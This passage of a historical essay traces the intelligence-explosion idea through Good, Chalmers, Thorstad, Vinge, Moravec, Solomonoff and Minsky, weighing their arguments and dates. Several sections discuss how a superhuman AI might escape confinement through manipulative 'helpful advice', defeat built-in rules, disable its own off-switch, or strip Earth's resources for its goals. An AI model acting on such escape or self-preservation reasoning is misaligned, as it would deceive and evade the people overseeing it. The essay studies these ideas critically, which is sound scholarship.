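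Barrat's report seems sound. It depends on a single unpublished document, but he quotes it directly, and Pendleton had told him about Good's change of mind before she found it. Virginia Tech, where Good taught from 1967, reissued the paper in 2005 with its opening sentence unchanged, but this is weak evidence against Barrat because reprints don't normally revise the text.

Barrat's word "U-turn" is a bit strong. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1958, and in 1965 he had written that the benefits depended on keeping the machine under control. By 1998 he was no longer confident that anyone would be able to do so. His reason was rivalry between countries, which appears in neither earlier text. In the lecture, the outcome had depended instead on what aim people gave the machines.

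### The argument, premise by premise

Good's argument takes three sentences. Chalmers, who thought academics had neglected it, expanded it to several pages so that opponents could see which step they had to deny. He defines "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. Therefore, there will be AI++.

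Chalmers qualifies the argument in two ways. The first step may take centuries and each of the others decades, which is slower than most believers expect. Each step also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. His conclusion is therefore compatible with people deliberately preventing the explosion.

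Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely, and a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. Someone who believes that a non-physical mind controls the brain can resist this argument. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which engineers have, though this can be resisted by anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck. Objections about consciousness don't affect either argument, because Chalmers judges intelligence only by what a system does.

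The second premise holds only if people can easily improve the method that produces AI. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers observes, getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer has the same weakness, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent than the original. Ordinary programs and learning algorithms, by contrast, can nearly always be improved.

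Good's own contribution is the third premise, which Chalmers states as a mathematical induction. Suppose the first machine more intelligent than any human, AI₁, surpasses its makers by some margin. If every machine AIₙ can build a successor AIₙ₊₁ that surpasses it by a similar margin, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

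The thesis matters because percentage gains compound. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, the *n*th successor is at 1.1ⁿ times the starting level, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. Chalmers also considers a series in which a gain of 10% allows only 5% at the next step, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21, so the machines keep improving but never get more than about 21% above the starting level.

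He doesn't need the thesis to be true of every possible machine. It is enough that it holds for one type that people can build, and for a limited number of steps, say a hundred. Nor does he need intelligence to be a single thing, which answers part of the complaint that the idea comes from IQ testing. Take any skill that helps a system to build systems with more of the same skill, and call it *G*. Programming might be one. If *G* can explode, then any other ability that rises with *G* will rise too. Chalmers thinks this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. The version with *G* is the better argument, and it is close to what Good actually wrote, since his machine only has to be good at designing machines. (Ray Solomonoff's argument of 1985, that faster computers would shorten the time between generations, is separate, and either could be true without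 the other.)

### Whether the improvements run out

The main objection to the intelligence explosion is that research yields diminishing returns. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than 40 drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. The capacity of computer chips kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because enormous increases in labour and money made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

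Bottlenecks also limit how fast a machine can improve itself. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. A machine that improves its own software in an afternoon may still have to wait for a factory to make new hardware. Thorstad adds that in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance.

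That last piece of evidence is weakened by its dependence on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating can equally be called exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had already warned that a change of scale can make his argument succeed or fail. He said it should use a measure that matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but there is no agreed measure of that kind.

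Chalmers responds to the worry about diminishing returns by arguing that a 10% increase in ability is, if anything, likely to produce a gain of more than 10% in the next generation, because small differences between designers have large effects. Turing's abilities, he says, differed only a little from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that a single case from the early days of computing, when good ideas were easier to find, can't show that the gains will last. He also objects that Turing stood out as a designer, and that many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design anything of the kind. Both points seem right, so the Turing example is not enough to support Chalmers's premise.

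A better reply starts from Thorstad's own chip figures. Research became eighteen times less productive, yet the doubling continued because effort grew enough to make up for it. If machines do the research, the supply of researchers could grow with every improvement, since a program can be copied. Thorstad is right that easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them, but that doesn't settle whether difficulty or the supply of researchers would grow faster. His case is strongest against the claim he set out to attack, that machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people, with progress accelerating until they do. Good's paper says only that human intelligence would be left far behind, which might happen even if improvement stopped after a few dozen rounds. *Rebooting the Singularity* offers two strategies for defending the singularity hypothesis against its recent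 critics.

Economists have since made the question measurable in principle. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw AI progress as a diagram of feedback loops and give each link an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. In an invented example with a single loop, if a 10% rise in AI ability raises research output by 5%, and a 10% rise in research output raises AI ability by 12%, the elasticities are 0.5 and 1.2, and their product is 0.6. A first gain of 10% then leads to one of 6%, then 3.6%, and the gains die away. With a product above one, each gain would be larger than the last. Chalmers's shrinking series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% is the case where the product is one half.

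They estimated in September 2026 that the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though the loops appear to be getting stronger. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, so the trend deserves more trust than the estimate of the loops' current strength. They also separate narrow from broad ability, since AI systems might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at other valuable work. Chalmers had left open this link between *G* and other abilities, while Good, who expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, had assumed it would hold.

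## Vernor Vinge's singularity essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge gave the intelligence explosion the name many people now use for it, the Singularity. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, a public university about 450 miles from San Francisco, and wrote science fiction during the summers and over Christmas. The idea made his fiction harder to write, because a novelist who expects minds far beyond ours within decades can't easily describe the world after they arrive.

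The first story Vinge sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about amplifying intelligence with a computer, and its ending hinted at how radically that might change things. By his own account, he first used the word "singularity" for such a change in 1982. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he did so on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In Lightspeed's 2012 interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and James Hogan took part, and that the term was the only thing he said there that made a difference.

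These accounts all come from Vinge, and the earliest dates from 2001, but he is probably right. The association, now called AAAI, held its conference in Pittsburgh on 18–20 August 1982, and Vinge used the word in print within five months.

Vinge first published the idea in a column for *Omni*, a New York magazine of science and science fiction, in January 1983. History of Information dates the column to January 1993, only two months before his 1993 talk. However, Vinge's own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, has January 1983, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the column from page 10 of the 1983 issue. Vinge wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then become as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century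 ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few travellers reach the far future and find that the rest of humanity has vanished.

Vinge recalled that NASA asked him for a talk in 1992 or 1993. He gave it at VISION-21, a symposium held on 30–31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and NASA printed the text in the proceedings. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Until then he had lived in San Diego but presented the idea in Pennsylvania, New York and Ohio.

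### Stewart Brand's invitation

The essay came to the Bay Area through Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to useful tools and books for the counterculture of the late 1960s. Brand was in Sausalito, guest-editing an issue of the catalog's successor, *Whole Earth Review*. In his introduction to the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he writes that Vinge's idea had haunted him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*. He invited Vinge to write about it, and Vinge, who had just given a paper on the subject, revised it and sent it in. Brand's issue came out in the summer of 1993, and Vinge's essay appeared in the winter issue.

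Brand's summer 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review* is an excellent example of the mixture Barbrook and Cameron described two years later. The names on its cover include the satirist Paul Krassner and the cartoonist Robert Crumb, veterans of the 1960s underground press, alongside Jaron Lanier, who popularised virtual reality, and Kevin Kelly, an editor at the new San Francisco magazine *Wired*. Brand told readers he had been tempted to devote the issue to what went right and wrong with the Sixties. Kelly interviewed Vinge for *Wired* in 1995, and Elon University keeps an extract of the interview in its collection of early predictions about the internet.

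Vinge's own opinions overlap with the Californian Ideology too. He writes that if the Singularity can happen, it will, which is a form of technological determinism. He took the anarchy of the internet's growth as evidence of its potential. According to *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said in a 2008 conversation that he would rather rely on the internet and free markets to steer technology than on any elite.

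So the critics have a better case with Vinge than with Good. The dates still limit their case, because Vinge had first published the idea ten years before *Whole Earth Review* printed it, and Brand had come across it in a novel. The essay's acknowledgments contain one other link to Silicon Valley. Vinge thanks two people for discussing the draft, Howard Davidson of Sun Microsystems and a colleague in San Diego.

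The magazine version is shorter than the NASA one and a little less dark. Vinge kept the warning that humanity might become extinct, but dropped the abstract, where he had announced that the human era would end. He also dropped a remark that the engineer Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, saw superhuman machines as a threat to people's position.

### From better hardware to a runaway

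Vinge lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive. Engineers might build computers that are awake and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the brain itself. The first three depend largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his forecast on that trend. When the writer Charles Platt pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

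The forecast depends heavily on the computing power of the brain, which is unknown. Vinge describes an August 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000. Another suspected that single neurons have far more computing power than people assumed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in about 20 years and the larger one in about 66.

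Vinge thought that if the larger gap was real, hardware would stop improving early in the 21st century because nobody would be able to automate the design work, and no runaway would ever begin. He expected that people would then look back on it as a golden age and also as the end of progress.

The rest of Vinge's argument is about how fast progress would be if superhuman intelligence arrived. An animal species adapts to a problem only as fast as natural selection allows, but people can try out possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster. A mind that could do this much faster still would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. It would also create its successor in less time than we took to create it.

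Vinge is interested in how long each machine takes to design, which puts him closer to Solomonoff than to Good and Chalmers, who were interested in how much better each machine is than the last. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first superhuman machine needs ten years to design the next, and that every later machine needs half as long as the one before. The waiting times are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20 years, however many generations there are. Thorstad's objection applies here too, since the waiting times need not shrink if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Vinge's only reply would be the analogy with evolution.

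The word "singularity" refers to a limit on what an observer can understand. Vinge told *Lightspeed* that Mark Twain, if brought into the present, would understand our world in a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. People looking at the world after the Singularity would be in the goldfish's position. Vinge credits von Neumann, who had used the word for rapid technical progress in general, but Vinge's Singularity has to be caused by a mind smarter than ours.

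### Why bans, locks and rules would fail

Vinge quotes Good's proviso that the machine must be docile, and then argues against every way he can think of to satisfy it.

Vinge first argues that prohibition would fail. Even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, he says, work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. In his view, a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Good gave the same reason, rivalry between countries, for his own pessimism in 1998, but it is unknown whether he got it from Vinge. In 2008 Vinge added that suppression usually confines a technology to elites or the military and leaves the planning to self-appointed experts.

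This argument conflicts with Vinge's claim elsewhere in the essay that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If he is right, the country that wins the race gets nothing it can use, and a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat on a ban. Competition explains the earlier steps much better, since each of them brings an advantage. It explains the last step only if nobody can tell which step is the last. Vinge did think the decisive event might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they were just adjusting some parameters.

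The second way to keep control is to confine the machine. Vinge reports that Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could confine superhuman devices with rules or physical barriers, examine their output, and use it safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, he says, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

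At that speed, the prisoner lives three years in about a minute and a half of the masters' time, and some 38,000 years in two weeks. This gives him more time to think but no more information. In a minute and a half the masters can read perhaps a page, and if they take a day to answer each message, he waits about 2,700 years. The masters are safe if they never act on his messages, but they built him for his advice. To benefit from it, they must eventually do something he suggests without fully understanding it, and the less they are willing to do, the less useful he is to them. Vinge removed the words about helpful advice from the magazine version, where the captive simply finds a way to escape, and this weakens the argument.

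Vinge calls a human mind running very fast "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would be qualitatively better. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and clearly thinks it wouldn't. He says most speculation about superintelligence is about the weak kind, but that thinking about the strong kind gives a better idea of what is coming.

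The third way is to build rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge thinks that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous models. That seems plausible for rules that forbid what the machine would otherwise do, but it doesn't follow for a machine that wants what its makers want, because the rules would have nothing to forbid. Vinge mentions such a machine only as Asimov's dream, a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, and he cut the passage from the magazine version.

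### The missing account of goals

Readers of Vinge's captive story are likely to agree that the prisoner would escape, partly because they would want to escape themselves, but Vinge never explains why a machine would want to.

His account of what might go wrong has the same gap. He writes that the time after the Singularity could be "pretty bad", with human extinction one possibility, though perhaps not the most frightening. He suggests thinking about how people treat animals. Advanced minds would still have uses for components about as intelligent as we are. Some of these might only process signals, and others might be humanlike but so single-minded that we would put them in a mental hospital. These components might be the closest thing to humans left.

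An analogy with animals can show that the strong sometimes treat the weak badly, but not that machines would. People also keep pets and set aside nature reserves. Orthogonality, instrumental convergence and value fragility would give reasons to expect bad treatment from machines, but Vinge states none of the three. He also suggests that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one descended from animals with fangs and talons. Omohundro's chess machine, however, disables its plug despite having no such ancestry.

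Vinge comes closest to giving a reason why machines might behave well when he cites a rule he attributes to Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He calls the rule wonderful but admits that most of his friends don't believe in it, since it is hard to say what the superior gains by following it. He concludes that the new era would be too different from ours for ordinary ideas of good and evil to fit.

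The rule also bears on whether Vinge came up with the idea of a runaway independently. He told Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's paper, which sounds as if he found it after having the idea himself, and that most people who think about technical progress run into the idea on their own. But in the notes to the 1993 essay he says he clearly remembers hearing of Good's rule in the 1960s, though he can't say where. He could also have heard of the runaway by word of mouth in those years.

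### Making people smarter instead

Vinge recommended more attention to intelligence amplification (IA), his term for using computers and networks to make human minds more capable. People usually imagined that superhuman intelligence would come from an AI project, but he thought IA was a much easier route because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He did not want less money for AI research, but he wanted people to recognize that work on networks and interfaces was just as profound.

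His proposals range from modest to alarming. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a program, and artists to work with computers as partners. A direct link to the brain that carried only 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Vinge therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow up around the electrodes. The internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list, and he thought it might lead to the Singularity first.

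Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer, but he admitted he couldn't show that it was. One person who read the draft told him that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Millions of years of evolution have also made humans see competition as deadly, and amplification would not change that. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) repeated that sudden amplification would not be especially safe, since people are "naturally bloody-minded", although gradual amplification might be better. He also stood by both of his dates for the singularity, the later of which is still four years away.

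This half of the essay, unlike Good's texts, does depend on a transhumanist premise. Vinge even says he might wish to become one of the superhuman minds himself. Transhumanists accordingly took up his ideas. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Good, Bostrom, Drexler and Moravec, to criticise the idea, then opened the debate to the Extropians' mailing list. Max More and Natasha Vita-More later included the essay, as *Technological Singularity*, in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). But Vinge had published the idea in 1983, before the Extropians organised, and the runaway itself does not depend on that premise, because it works the same way if only the machines improve.

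Vinge and Moravec first met at the Pittsburgh conference in 1982, where Moravec agreed with Vinge on everything except the word "singularity". He said that anyone whose own mind was growing would find the change smooth and perfectly clear, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge, however, told Orban in 2008 that the change might be over in about a hundred hours. He found this very scary, though most of his friends thought it terribly unlikely.

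## American computer scientists on machines that replace humans

Moravec had worked out his own view of the machines' future before he met Vinge. He grew up in Canada and became a doctoral student at Stanford University's AI laboratory, in Silicon Valley. The essays he wrote there on the subject include *Intelligent Machines* (1977) and *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). The fullest is *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he dated July 1976 and revised in 1978. *Analog*, a New York science fiction magazine, printed a version in 1979.

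His job was to make a vehicle with a television camera drive itself around obstacles. The program needed several minutes of computing for each picture, so one test took hours, and he couldn't try any idea that would make it ten times slower. He concluded that AI researchers were using machines about a million times too slow. He thought they avoided saying so partly because they feared losing their funding.

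Moravec also thought intelligence was easier to build than people assumed, because it had evolved more than once. The octopus is a mollusk, and its brain and eyes evolved separately from ours. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked bowl, keeps retreating to its lair in frustration, then comes out, grips the bowl and pulls the cork. One objection to Chalmers is that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, but luck is a poor explanation if intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals. However, the octopus is evidence only that evolution can reach an octopus's level of intelligence more than once, and a technological species has evolved just once.

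### A million times too slow

Moravec compared the brain with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, and made the comparison in two ways.

The first estimate was based on eyesight. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain, so he treated an image as a million points. The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, such as finding edges, and the eye takes in about ten images a second. The brain therefore performs about 10,000 of these operations a second. A PDP-10 with carefully written code needed 160 seconds for one, so the brain was 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast. He then divided this by ten because a computer can skip unnecessary work.

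The second method measured how many different things a machine might do next. If a device can move to any of *N* equally likely states in time *t*, its computing power is log₂*N* / *t* bits per second. A rock has almost none, because its state barely changes. Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and able to change every thousandth of a second. That gives 40 trillion bits per second. The figure for the PDP-10 was 8.5 million, nearly five million times less, and he rounded this ratio to a million. Both estimates depend on the assumption that neurons do fairly simple work, which a minority at Vinge's 1992 workshop doubted.

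The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. By 1978, $1,000 bought a small computer not much weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. At the old rate, that total would take 15 years to fall to a million dollars. Moravec expected it to take ten, because manufacturers were about to put processors in washing machines and cars and would cut the price a hundredfold in the first five years. He therefore expected hardware equal to a human brain by about 1988, and expected it to sell for the price of a pocket calculator about 15 years later. He assumed that software would keep pace.

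Twenty years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s. His hardware forecast was quite good. A graphics card for a home computer now does roughly 100 trillion operations a second, about his 1998 estimate for the brain.

### Outclassed

In the Stanford essay, Moravec lists the advantages of a machine that is only as clever as a person. It costs less to make and keep, works without tiring and can operate in space. People can also set it to improve its own hardware and software, so each generation is smarter and cheaper than the last. This is Good's argument, though Good isn't in Moravec's references. Moravec concludes: "Regardless of how benevolent these machines are made, homo sapiens will simply be outclassed."

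In Moravec's account, machines outclass humans through economic competition. A space colony of robots needs no air or gravity, so it can build copies of itself faster than a colony that has to house people. To use invented figures, if a human colony doubled in size every 25 years and a robot colony every five, then after a century the human colony would be 16 times its original size and the robot colony about a million times. Moravec expects the ratio of people to machines to approach zero, so that a descendant of "our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe".

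However, the human share can approach zero without anyone dying, and Moravec's example has room for more people than before. He supports the step from a small share to disappearance only by remarking that the humans in a mixed society would become a "parasitic drag".

He didn't think this was as bad as it sounds. He argued that each of us has to die anyway, and that the machines could take with them everything we consider important, including the information in our genes, and for their own benefit probably should. He thought trying to hold them back would be suicidal in the long run, because sooner or later there will be a deadly virus, an asteroid or an invasion from the stars, and a larger and more capable culture could deal with it better.

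That last argument rests on a comparison between headlong growth and almost no growth. A culture that spent an extra century developing its machines could still learn to deflect asteroids, and its people would be there to protect.

The argument reappears in Moravec's book *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in 1988, when Moravec was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, quotes the passage in a timeline of early ideas (lukeprog, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). It says that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but that we have very little choice, then goes on to the virus, the asteroid and the invaders in almost the same words as the Stanford essay. Much of the book's best-known argument was therefore ten years old and came from the Bay Area rather than Pittsburgh.

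Moravec offers "the egomaniacs among us" a way to keep up with the machines. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, examines a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that simulates them and wires it in. The patient presses a button to switch between the neurons and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and starts on the next clump. Eventually the whole mind runs on a computer, where it can think a thousand times faster, make copies of itself and merge its memories with other people's. Moravec expects people to borrow each other's talents so often that individuality wears away and a community mind takes its place, perhaps including dolphins and giant squid.

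The Stanford essays are better evidence for a Californian origin than anything Good or Vinge wrote. Moravec lived and worked in the Bay Area, and the slow computer that prompted his calculations was there too. The idea of merging minds fits the counterculture, and his references include two books by John Lilly, a dolphin researcher with a large following there. Most of his other references are to *Scientific American* and to works on nerves and electronics.

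The idea of machines as our successors is far older than Moravec's work. The timeline starts with "Darwin among the Machines", which Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand, published in 1863. Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors, and he wanted every machine destroyed. Moravec added a hardware estimate and an economic argument, and he welcomed the prospect of being succeeded by machines.

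Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines replacing humans, but in 1991 Ars Electronica, an arts festival in Linz, Austria, described his forecast as a "horror scenario" of a society that would work very nicely without us. *The Universal Robot*, an essay he wrote in Pittsburgh that year, predicted a first stage of robots with the senses and movement of a reptile within about a decade. *Robot* (Oxford University Press, 1999) predicted later stages comparable to a mouse and then a monkey, followed by human-level machines around 2040.

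### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, working in Massachusetts, made the most explicit calculation of how fast machines might overtake people. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), Grace Solomonoff recounts that he was at Dartmouth College in 1956 when AI got its name, and that he later discovered algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction. His paper *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), published in *Human Systems Management*, gives his address as Oxbridge Research, Cambridge, Massachusetts.

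Solomonoff thought the hard part was a general theory of problem solving, which might take one to fifty years. He expected machines that improved themselves and machines that read English to follow within five or ten years, and a machine about as capable as a human scientist a few years after that. His model begins when people can afford to build many such machines.

Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Let *R* be yearly spending, on a scale where *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. The model has two equations:

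*dc/dt = R x*

*d(ln x)/dt = A c*

The first means that the community grows as fast as money can buy artificial scientists. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of scientists working on it. The human community alone was halving the price about every four years, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2*R*, and therefore

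*dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2*

Because of the square, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Once the community is ten times its original size, it doubles in about seven months and again in three and a half. All later doublings also happen within 14 months of its reaching that size. Solomonoff calls the moment when *c* becomes infinite the "infinity point". It comes after 4.6 years if *R* is 1, 11 years if *R* is 0.1, and 21.5 years if *R* is 0.01.

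Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 brains would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes *R* equal to 0.1, which puts the infinity point at about 2036, if the machines know how to do science by 2025. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and instead expected the scientific community to become at least 100 times as large within those 11 years.

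The second equation is the weak point. Thorstad's chip figures imply that research effort grew about eighteenfold while the doubling time stayed at about two years. If progress were proportional to effort, chips would have been doubling about every 40 days by the end.

If instead it takes twice as many scientists to maintain the pace each time computing becomes twice as cheap, the second equation becomes *d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = *Ac*/*x*, and the infinity disappears. With *R* at 0.1, the community still grows rapidly, eventually doubling about every five years. Solomonoff partly answers this objection in an afterthought to the paper. He believed that a machine with *n* times the capacity does much more than *n* times the science, because its parts share ideas more fully than scientists can by talking to each other. Nobody knew in 1985 how large that advantage would be.

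He worried mainly about the speed of change. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving in one year. He hoped the machines would explain each new technology and predict its effects on society, and he thought people would be foolish to use a technology that nobody could explain to them. People still make the decisions in his account, and he does not discuss machines replacing them or what goals the machines might have.

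### Fredkin, Minsky and Kurzweil

Edward Fredkin, a professor of computer science at MIT in Massachusetts, worried about machines replacing humans. The writer Pamela McCorduck interviewed him for *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI published by W. H. Freeman in San Francisco in 1979. (She talks about the book in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Pamela McCorduck*.) Fredkin warned her that once machines began to get smart they would get very smart very fast, and told her that his colleagues were annoyed when he brought this up. He thought a single laboratory, such as Stanford's in California, might suddenly find itself with immense power.

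Fredkin's MIT colleague Marvin Minsky wrote in the 1960s, in a passage quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, that it was unreasonable to expect machines to come close to human intelligence and then stop, and that people might not be able to keep control of them. In 1984 he wrote the afterword to Vinge's *True Names*, a short novel about hackers published by Bluejay Books in New York. Minsky (1984) warned there that it is dangerous to hand over a wish without understanding how the servant will carry it out, as in the stories of Faust and the Sorcerer's Apprentice, and that more can go wrong when the servant has more methods to choose from. He thought the greatest danger would come from programs designed to increase their own power, because the slightest careless mistake could lead them to put their own goals before ours.

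Ten years later Minsky was much more cheerful in "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", published in October 1994 in *Scientific American*, a New York magazine. He argued that human minds are too small for what they might do. He cited an estimate that people store about two bits a second, which over a hundred years of twelve-hour days comes to some three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. He proposed replacing the brain part by part with better machinery, much as Moravec had proposed. He concluded that robots will inherit the earth, but that "they will be our children".

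Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who built reading machines for the blind, also worked in Massachusetts. The MIT Press published his *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1990, and Viking in New York published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. In the second book he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. That is 500 times Moravec's figure from the 1970s, although the two men weren't counting quite the same thing. Kurzweil still expected a $1,000 computer to match his own figure by about 2020, because a factor of 500 is only nine doublings. He expected people to merge with their machines until the difference between them no longer meant much.

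The view that machines replacing humans would be welcome therefore had one important source in the Bay Area, Moravec, and several in Massachusetts. Later Californian writers knew the Massachusetts work. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from Berkeley, list Minsky's afterword and Solomonoff's paper among earlier discussions of the intelligence explosion.

### Children or strangers

Moravec and the later writers on AI risk disagree about what the machines will value. Moravec predicts that machines will outclass us whatever their goals, and he can accept this because he expects them to carry on our culture, as children do. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such successors may value nothing we value, and if value fragility is true, inheriting most of our values might not be enough. Good had raised a further doubt in 1970, in a passage quoted in the timeline. If machines can't be conscious,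 a world of machines alone would be pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest in it.

The later arguments also explain how a shrinking share could lead to extinction, a step Moravec left out. In Minsky's example, people ask a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. To get more computing power, the machine turns the Earth into computers, and everyone dies. It does this because it needs the matter people live on, not because it competes with them or dislikes them.

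Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled this mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent a score for the state of each. The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is always the same, as the machine's would be for the region where people live. Some plans in that region produce at least as many resources as they use, as building solar panels can. The agent loses nothing by following such a plan, and the resources can only widen its choices elsewhere. An agent that picks the best available plan therefore has no reason to leave the region alone, and has a reason to strip it whenever the resources are useful elsewhere.

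Other writers had argued that intelligent machines would trade with us, or would leave our matter alone because the universe has so much. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only while trade gains it more than force would. Abundance elsewhere doesn't protect people if taking their region uses few resources. Both conclusions assume an agent powerful enough to take what it wants, with a fixed goal it pursues without limit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim only that the result holds as far as such simple models apply to reality.

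The example is hard to date. Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit it to Minsky, citing the 2010 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook but nothing by Minsky himself. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different words, and refers readers to a fuller discussion in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), published by the Singularity Institute.

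The earliest firm date for the example is therefore 2001, seven years before Omohundro's paper on AI drives. If Minsky thought of it first, the reasoning behind instrumental convergence was known at MIT before then. His 1984 afterword makes that plausible, but it warns about careless design and misunderstood wishes, whereas the Riemann machine does exactly what people asked.

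## European researchers on self-improving machines and war over AI

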